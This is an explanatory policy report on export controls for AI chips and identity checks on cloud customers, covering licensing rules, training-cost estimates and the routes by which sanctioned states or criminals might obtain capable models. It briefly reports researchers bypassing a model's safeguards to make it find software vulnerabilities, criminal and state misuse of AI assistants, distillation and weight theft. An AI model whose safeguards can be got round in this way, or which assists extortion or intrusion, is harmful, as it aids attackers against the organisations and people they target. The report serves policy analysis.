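# A global export control regime for AI chips, with identity checks on cloud customers

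## What the regime would control, and the terms it uses

Under a proposed global export control regime for AI chips, the countries that make advanced AI chips would license their sale abroad, and the companies that rent out computing power on those chips would check who their customers are. The aim is to stop terrorist groups, criminals and sanctioned states (governments under broad embargo, such as North Korea or Iran) from building or running the most capable AI models. An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or to a given user or use, without a government licence. A suppliers' regime is a group of countries able to supply a sensitive good who agree on what to license and to whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is one example, but there is no such regime for AI chips.

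Existing export controls on AI chips are mostly American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it claims authority over many chips that foreign firms make outside the United States. The older rules govern who may buy chips and where the chips may go. A newer rule concerns data centres' customers. Since November 2026, suppliers have had to find out whom a foreign data centre serves before they ship to it, according to National Law Review (2026).

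### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training and running the network both consist largely of multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time does them far faster than an ordinary processor. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first built to draw images and which AI researchers began to use seriously around 2010 to 2012.

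One chip is far too slow to train an advanced AI model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A single H100 running at that speed would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand of them would need about two months, and longer in practice, because real systems run well below their peak speed. The chips must also exchange results constantly during training, so developers put them in one building, or in a few closely linked ones, with fast networking between them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced models usually require tens of thousands of chips, with matching power and cooling.

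Running a finished model for millions of users takes enormous computing capacity, often several times what training took. One copy serving one user takes very little by comparison, and engineers can often compress a model to run on weaker hardware. Chip controls therefore most affect those who want to train a leading model or run one on a large scale.

### From designer to cloud customer

The designer of an AI chip, most often Nvidia, sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that etches circuits into silicon wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes.

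The processor, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, then needs high-bandwidth memory close by. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States as producers of this memory. TSMC also does most of the packaging, mounting the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Fabrication takes place roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging roughly eight weeks before. A server maker fits the packaged chips into machines, commonly eight to a server, and a data centre operator installs thousands of these servers. The final user is a developer or business, which very often rents the chips.

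Estimates of Nvidia's dominance depend on what they count. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the data-centre GPU market at over 90%. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) also counts the other types of AI chips that Google and Amazon design, and puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at over 60%.

Some of the narrow points are more closely tied to AI than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. The rest of that silicon went into phones, personal computers and other products. A licence rule on high-bandwidth memory would therefore affect almost only AI, while a rule on advanced fabrication in general would also affect many other goods. The US has already restricted memory exports to China. Epoch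 AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls effectively closed that market.

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A regime that covered only hardware buyers would therefore miss most of the chips' users.

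### Why hardware and not software

A developer uses computing power, or compute, along with data, algorithms and skilled people to produce a trained model. Sastry and colleagues rated each of these on four properties that make a thing governable: whether an outsider can detect it, whether a supplier can withhold it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether few firms supply it.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
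|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the judgements of researchers who favour exploring compute as a policy tool, but the physical facts behind the top row are clear. A chip is in one place at a time, a seller can refuse to hand it over, and a buyer cannot copy it. A trained model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad without going through customs. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, published software and technology fall outside the US export rules, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to produce firearms.

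Chips are "quantifiable" in the sense that they can be counted, but nobody keeps a worldwide register of individual chips. An international registry is among the ideas that Sastry and colleagues put forward for study. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a total Epoch worked out from company accounts and analysts' reports. That hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the largest sites are hard to hide.

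### One licence application

Suppose a company in the United States wants to sell servers containing Nvidia H200 chips, the H100's successor, to an internet company in Shanghai. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, govern the sale. Whether the seller needs a licence depends mainly on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

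The seller first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of sensitive goods. The list includes advanced AI chips and the servers that hold them, but not most everyday products. The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

The seller must next check the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, so a listed AI chip needs a licence to go there. The seller must then screen the buyer. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes several lists of restricted parties. The best known is the Entity List, which names parties that officials reasonably believe threaten US national security or foreign policy interests. Finally, the seller must consider the use.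 If it learned that the servers would help to design a biological weapon, it would need a licence for that reason alone, whatever the item and wherever the buyer.

A sale that requires a licence may still be approved. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell H200s to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved chips of this class to case-by-case review, with conditions. The law firm Pillsbury lists some of them: a laboratory in the United States must test the product, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, and the application must address how the buyer will prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Chips more powerful than the H200 still face the presumption of denial.

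Altering the Shanghai sale one fact at a time separates the four kinds of control:

- If the seller ships office furniture in place of servers, the control by item falls away, though a buyer on the Entity List could still make a licence necessary.
- If the servers go to a data centre in Norway with ordinary European customers, the control by destination falls away and the sale needs no licence.
- If the Norwegian buyer turns out to be a subsidiary of the Shanghai company, the seller needs a licence again, because of the end user.
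- If the buyer is Norwegian through and through but plans to rent a large block of the chips to a company in Shanghai, the licence requirement comes back under an end-use control, a rule that turns on what someone will do with the item, wherever it goes.

The last case depends largely on what the seller knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by choosing not to check.

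The State Department, not BIS, decides which countries belong in D:5, because the group follows US arms embargoes. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic. Specialists disagree on how many countries are in it. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24. Katten's list includes Cambodia, which BIS had removed that February in its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). The chip rules usually add Macau to the D:5 countries.

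A list of countries is of limited use against a terrorist group or a criminal gang, which can buy from anywhere. The only controls that apply to such buyers directly are those on end users and end uses, and the US Treasury's separate sanctions lists of named terrorists and drug traffickers. These controls work only if the seller finds out who is really buying.

US export controls can apply even when the seller is not American. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology or tools, so its law partly serves as a global regime. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and according to National Law Review, it remains subject to them after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

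### Renting in place of buying

Customers can get computing power without owning chips, because cloud companies rent capacity by the hour. The customer sends in work over a network and receives the results. This is usually called remote access, which *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains as using chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology. For years BIS advised that such a service was not subject to the EAR, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. An embargoed company could therefore hope to rent access abroad to chips it could not import.

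Identity checks are meant to close this gap. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a seller to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. The American version places much of this duty on the hardware supplier, which must ask a foreign data centre whether its customers have owners in D:5 countries. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Katten advises data centres to check the ultimate owners of their customers as well as the names on the contracts, since a contract may be with a reseller or a subsidiary.

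KYC also guards against diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a user or place that the licence rules forbid. An inspector could in principle notice that a diverted chip is missing, but a forbidden rental leaves every chip in its recorded location, so only the customer records could reveal it.

### What the regime is not

Three other proposals also rely on controlling computing power or address the same dangers, and people often use arguments for one to support another.

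A limit on training would restrict how much computing power anyone, including the largest American companies, may use to train a model. Sastry and colleagues describe one physical version, in which chipmakers would restrict the connections between chips so that no one could assemble a cluster above a certain size. An export control regime sets no such limit, so a licensed buyer in an approved country may train as large a model as it can pay for. The regime controls who may use the chips, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model built by a customer who passes every check.

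A verification treaty would let states confirm that others were keeping an agreement about training. To do that, they would need to know what the chips were computing, perhaps through monitoring designed to keep commercial secrets private. Export licensing depends mainly on who will hold or use the chips, though some American rules also depend on what the chips are used for. The November 2026 rule, for example, exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, and it covers customers who train models on behalf of companies in D:5 countries. Even so, the government relies on what suppliers and data centres find out and declare, and no state inspects another's training runs.

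Other restrictions apply to finished models instead of chips. A developer might refuse to serve certain users, or a government might require a licence to export a model's parameters. The United States briefly adopted the second approach in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences worldwide for advanced chips and, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes, for the unpublished parameters of the most advanced models. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded the control on parameters while keeping its main controls on chips.

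The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Because no one can recall parameters that people have already downloaded, a chip licence can only limit how much hardware a forbidden user has for training a rival model, adapting the published one, or running many copies at once.

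## Whether denying chips keeps advanced models from terrorists and sanctioned states

The argument for denying chips has four premises:

1. Training a leading model takes more computing power than most organisations can assemble.
2. Licences and customer checks can keep that computing power from terrorists, criminals and sanctioned states.
3. Those users have no other way to obtain the capability.
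4. The resulting delay is worth what the controls cost everyone else.

Officials tend to argue for denying chips without distinguishing between kinds of forbidden users. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025), the stated goal of the AI Diffusion Rule was to keep advanced models from "malicious actors". That phrase covers a terrorist cell with a few thousand dollars, a ransomware gang with several million and a government that can spend billions, and the argument's premises do not hold equally well for all three.

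### What $20 million and $1 billion buy

Whether an organisation can assemble enough computing power is partly a matter of price. For a developer that rents its chips, the sum is:

operations = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the same relation in reverse to convert training figures into dollars. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a composite H100 rental price of $2.82 an hour, with longer contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. A large customer willing to sign a longer contract might therefore pay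 about $2.50 an hour.

| | $20 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours at $2.50 | 8 million | 400 million |
| Chips needed to use them up in 90 days | about 3,700 | about 185,000 |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Operations at 15% utilisation and $3.00 an hour | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The last row takes the pessimistic end of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese firms using the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has worse memory and slower connections. An inexperienced team might do as badly on better hardware.

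Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs above 10^25 operations puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 and Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. At these prices, GPT-4's run would cost about $37 million and Grok 4's nearly $900 million. So $20 million would cover about half of GPT-4's run, or all of a smaller run such as Inflection-2's (1.0 × 10^25), and $1 billion would cover Grok 4's. Some of the training figures are rough, because where developers published little, Epoch AI inferred the computing power from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose true figure it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

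Frontier training runs have also been growing about fivefold a year. Renting the chips for a run five times the size of Grok 4's would cost about $4.4 billion. Other estimates of current costs are lower, partly because the largest developers own chips or lease them on better terms. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to between $1 billion and $3 billion per model in late 2027. It estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A buyer also needs a site and a grid connection, and even renters cannot always get chips. SemiAnalysis marks shorter H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026.

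A final training run is also only a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, roughly 10% of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs. A newcomer that divided a total budget of $20 million as these three companies did would have between $2 million and $4.5 million for the final run, enough for 1 to 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

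A newcomer may be able to spend a smaller share of its computing power on experiments, because it can skip those whose results the leaders have already published or accidentally revealed. MiniMax's larger share for final training runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

Better algorithms also erode the barrier. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the trend has held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, matching GPT-4 at the end of 2026 would take about a fiftieth of the original computation, and the $37 million run would cost about $750,000. With a halving every 14 months, it would cost about $4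 million. Allowing for experiments in the same proportions as before, the whole project would cost somewhere between $3 million and $40 million. These figures extend an old trend by more than three years, and the paper measured how well models predict text, not how well they help an attacker. The scenario in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) also has the cost of reaching the previous frontier by building on published models falling, from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions, while the cost of a frontier run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion or more in 2030.

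Few can assemble the computing power to train the best model of the day, but the number who can reach any given level of capability grows over time. Epoch AI extrapolates from one notable model trained with over 10^26 operations in February 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### Who has the money

The plotters of the 11 September 2001 attacks spent between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission. At $2.50 an hour, $500,000 would rent an H100 for 200,000 hours, enough for a little over 1% of GPT-4's original training. Most terrorist groups have far less to spend on any one project. A lack of money and skilled people would stop them from training a leading model long before they needed a licence.

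Islamic State was an exception. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation, at King's College London, estimated that it took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014, when it governed several million people. In principle, that would have covered the larger budget in the table. But a group under air attack could hardly have run a data centre drawing more than 100 megawatts, so it would have had to rent computing power, and it would have needed a convincing false identity to rent that much.

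Criminals are better funded but have less reason to train a model, because they can pay monthly for a better one. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $814 million in ransomware payments across all gangs in 2024, and the security company Zscaler reported a single payment of $75 million that year. A successful gang could therefore afford the smaller budget.

Cost is less of an obstacle for the sanctioned states than for terrorists. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korea, the poorest of the three governments considered here. That one theft was worth more than the nominal price of Grok 4's training run. Refusing a licence to buyers like this may stop purchases they could otherwise afford.

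### How far controls have denied hardware to Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia had a sizeable stock of AI chips before the embargo that followed its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2021 the internet company Yandex had three machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total. The A100 is one generation older than the H100 and about a third as fast. If Yandex could have joined all three machines into one cluster running at 40% utilisation, GPT-4's training run would have taken about 17 months. No Russian machine has come close to the size of the clusters that American companies have built since.

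The embargo has slowed further purchases without ending them. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported from trade records that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Each server of that type holds eight AI chips. If all the servers arrived with a full set of H100s and were installed in one place, they could do as much computation in about ten weeks as GPT-4's training used. Neither condition is certain, and the shipments would still amount to less than a tenth of a 100,000-chip cluster. On this evidence, controls have kept Russia well behind the frontier but have not put the 2023 frontier out of its reach.

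Much less is public about Iran. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran in 2021 with an announced speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 0.56 × 10^15 operations per second. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 16-bit figures for AI chips. Simorgh's speed equals the 64-bit peak of eight or nine H100s, about one modern server.

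North Korea is already under something close to a worldwide embargo. UN Security Council Resolution 2397, of December 2017, bars all member states from supplying it with goods in customs chapters 84 and 85, which include computers and integrated circuits. Most of what outsiders know about its AI work comes from scientific papers. Hyuk Kim, writing for the specialist site 38 North in January 2024, found North Korean researchers applying machine learning to subjects such as reactor safety and war-gaming, and warned that they might use foreign cloud services to make up for their lack of hardware. The papers describe modest projects. They probably wouldn't mention a secret cluster, but one that could train a leading model would need so much power that it would be hard to hide in a country with chronic electricity shortages.

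Export controls are not the only thing holding back Russia, Iran and North Korea. These countries have no advanced chip industry, and heavy financial sanctions and weak or distorted economies would have held them back anyway. China is a better test of how chip controls affect a determined state, because it has money, engineers and its own chip designers. A November 2026 Epoch AI report by Ben Cottier estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet Huawei had already used Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, a model that Epoch AI estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If Huawei or another Chinese maker sold large numbers of such chips to Russia or Iran, an American embargo would matter much less.

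Buyers who cannot import chips can try to rent them. Since November 2026, US rules have required a licence to supply a data centre that provides companies headquartered in D:5 countries with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites TechCrunch's conversion of this limit to about 750 H100s. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations and cost $16 million to rent. That is under half the computation used to train GPT-4 and about 2% of that used to train Grok 4. The limit is therefore tight enough to stop a correctly identified customer from training a frontier model, but probably too loose to stop one from using 2026 methods to match GPT-4's performance.

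### Ways to a capable model without a training cluster

Few terrorists or sanctioned states would need to train a leading model from scratch. The simplest alternative is to download an open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, compared with about a year in its 2024 estimate. An average across many tests can hide a wider gap in the skills that matter most for misuse, but if the gap is only months, denying chips does little to keep advanced models from these groups.

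*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, responds to a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on its new model Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which published the weights of its original K2 model. However, the flaws were simple, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its model had revealed nothing new. Anthropic also maintains that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, published models can match a leading model on routine tasks and still lag on the difficult work that worries governments most.

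Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who need chips to train them. Controls that slow this training would also delay the release of models that anyone can download. This indirect effect may restrict terrorist groups more than any rule aimed at terrorism, but it depends on holding back many legitimate developers.

Distillation helps a developer catch up by training its model on the answers of a stronger one. It spares the developer much of the experimentation and data collection that the leader had to do, though not the final training itself. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. They also mention a finding by Andon Labs that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but put little weight on it, since a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web. MiniMax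 had a research budget of $141 million for computing power alone, all of it rented, so its case is better evidence of how distillation helps a serious company than of what a small gang could do with it.

An attacker could also steal the parameters, or weights, of a closed model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to do this and sorts defences into five levels by the attackers they should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. Weights have already leaked by simpler means. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later an anonymous user posted the files online. The risk of theft of the best-protected models comes mainly from states. A terrorist group would more likely benefit from a leak, because it would need only an internet connection to get the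 files.

The last route is to become a customer of the developer. In February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts linked to hacking groups from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which had used its models for tasks such as research, debugging code and drafting phishing messages. It judged that the models had given them only limited help. In August 2025 Anthropic reported more serious misuse. A criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. None of these users needed to own or knowingly rent an AI chip, because the developers supplied the computing power as part of the service. The cases became public because the developers were monitoring their own accounts. Such customers can also hide behind a stolen account or a shell company.

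Because there are so many routes to an advanced model, a chip control delays a particular user only as long as the fastest route still open to that user takes. If refusing licences would set back a state's own training by five years, but a comparable model will be free to download in six months, the control delays the state by six months. The delay might be the full five years for a capability that no developer publishes and that paid services successfully block.

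### Chips for running a model

A downloaded or stolen model needs chips to run, and defenders of chip controls argue that the controls can therefore still limit its use. How much they limit it depends on how many copies the user runs. One copy of a model with 600 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 300 gigabytes. A server of eight H100s holds 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for the working memory the model needs. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the server costs $20 an hour to rent, or about $175,000 a year. The budget for the September 2001 attacks would cover more than two years of rent.

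A customer of that size would fall below any plausible licence limit. The American threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 93 such servers, and each can handle many conversations at once. Adapting a published model to a new purpose usually takes more computation than asking it questions but far less than the original training, so it can also fall well under the limit. A seller that checks identities could still turn away a known terrorist, but a small order gives the seller no particular reason to be suspicious.

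Chip controls would, however, constrain large operations, even if a government had obtained the best model in the world for free. Such a government might want 10,000 of these servers to read its citizens' messages, attack thousands of networks at once or run a large automated research programme. That many servers would contain 80,000 chips and cost about $1.75 billion a year to rent. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 strengthen this argument because they use extra computation on each answer, so a user with few chips gets fewer or slower answers.

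TPP, the usual measure of chips, does not capture how well they run models very well because it counts only arithmetic speed. Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, also compares hardware by its memory and the communication between chips. A control meant to limit how many copies of a model a state could run would need to account for all three.

### What defenders could do with the time

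Supporters of compute controls have generally accepted that capabilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, starts from this point and argues that cheaper computing power and better algorithms have two effects at once. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and those with the most computing power can build something better than before (the performance effect). The large developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments time to prepare for their spread.

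In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw control of computing power as a way to gain time, but acknowledged that efficiency gains and small specialised models with dangerous abilities would limit its effect.

Anthropic used such an interval when it released Mythos 5 in June 2026. It gave the model to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, and offered the general public only the version with strong safeguards. The partners could then look for weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything comparable. They had this time because Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and chose whom to serve. Chip controls contributed at most indirectly, by keeping rivals behind.

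The value of a delay like this depends partly on how defenders use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group would do $4 billion of expected damage a year with some capability, and controls delay its acquisition by three months. The delay itself prevents $1 billion of damage. If defenders use the three months to halve the damage that the capability can do, they prevent a further $2 billion in every later year. The two sides can therefore agree about the length of the delay but disagree about its value if they expect different responses from defenders. Software companies can patch a vulnerability within weeks of learning about it, but hospitals and water utilities take much longer to install the patch, and a useful defence against some biological threats might take years.

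The controls also create licensing work, reduce sales and lead to refusals of harmless customers. It is unclear how much of that burden should be attributed to the fight against terrorism. The United States already bears most of it because of its rivalry with China, so adding a check for terrorists and criminals to its existing system may add little work or expense, and be worth doing for a small benefit. A country with no such system would take on the full burden for protection against users who mostly have easier routes. The fourth premise therefore seems strongest for sanctioned states seeking to train or run models on a large scale, and weakest for groups that need a single copy of an ordinary model.

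### Controlling the model instead

If many users can access a capable model without buying chips, governments might do better to control the models themselves. The United States has tried this in two ways.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would have presumed approval for close US partners, which Wiley Rein lists as 18 governments including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and denial for everyone else. A version of the foreign direct product rule would have extended the requirement to models that developers abroad had trained on controlled chips.

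The rule had broad exemptions, and Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three. The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted the weights of a closed model built on a published one, provided the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. At the rental price used above, 10^25 operations cost about $18 million, so this left considerable room for adaptation. The third exemption covered any closed model that had taken fewer operations to train than the largest published one.

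Under that last exemption, if xAI had published a model as large as Grok-3, the control would immediately have stopped applying to every closed model trained with fewer than 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The drafters had in effect written into the law the objection that there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free. But they measured "better" by training operations, which are an imperfect guide to ability. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring computation from test scores, DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 operations, though DeepSeek had used only 1.0 × 10^24. An efficient open model could therefore match a closed one in ability without exempting it from the control.

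*Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that BIS believed no existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, and that BIS never enforced them before the control ended on 19 November 2026. There is therefore no record of whether the control would have kept a model from anyone. It could have deterred a company from moving its model's parameters to a careless foreign host, but it would not have stopped theft, because thieves do not apply for licences.

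The second attempt concerned access to a model and lasted 18 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government directed it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would have to disable both models for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export control powers to regulate a particular frontier model.

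The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' report on getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique exposed only minor flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It then trained an additional filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

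In this episode, one letter ended a service for hundreds of millions of people within hours, whereas a chip control takes effect gradually, as hardware ages and buyers fail to replace it. The letter also cut off paying customers directly, which a chip control does not do. But American customers lost access too, although the order did not cover them, because, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. National Law Review adds that many people use a model indirectly, through an employer's software or an automated agent, so checking who logs in would not have been enough.

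Nationality was a poor guide to danger. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, it would have cut off a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Anyone cut off could also have turned to another company's model or an open-weight one. A narrower approach is to admit only customers the developer has already checked. Washington asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

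## How a rule decides which chips are controlled

A seller has to be able to tell from a chip's specifications whether selling it requires a licence. BIS therefore sets numerical limits, and it has changed both the numbers and what it measures several times since 2022. Chip designers could also use each published limit to work out how powerful a chip they could still sell without a licence.

### Processing performance and performance density

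To find a chip's TPP, the seller multiplies speed by bit length for each number format the chip can handle and takes the highest product. For the H100, which performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the sum is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its TPP is the same for both. Nvidia advertises doubled speeds for tables in which half the numbers are zero, but BIS does not count those speeds. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, or about 15% of the H100's.

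Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon from roughly the 16-nanometre generation onwards. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of such silicon and a density of about 19.4. The H20 has the same area, but much of its circuitry is disabled, so its density is only about 2.9.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip that reached both of two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculated in much the same way as TPP. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second.

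The rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to change only one specification. It cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and left the computing speed unchanged. Nvidia called the modified A100 the A800 and the modified H100 the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
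| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Slower links hamper training, but engineers can work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. According to its technical report, it reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. That left fewer units for computation, but this was a small loss compared with losing access to the chip.

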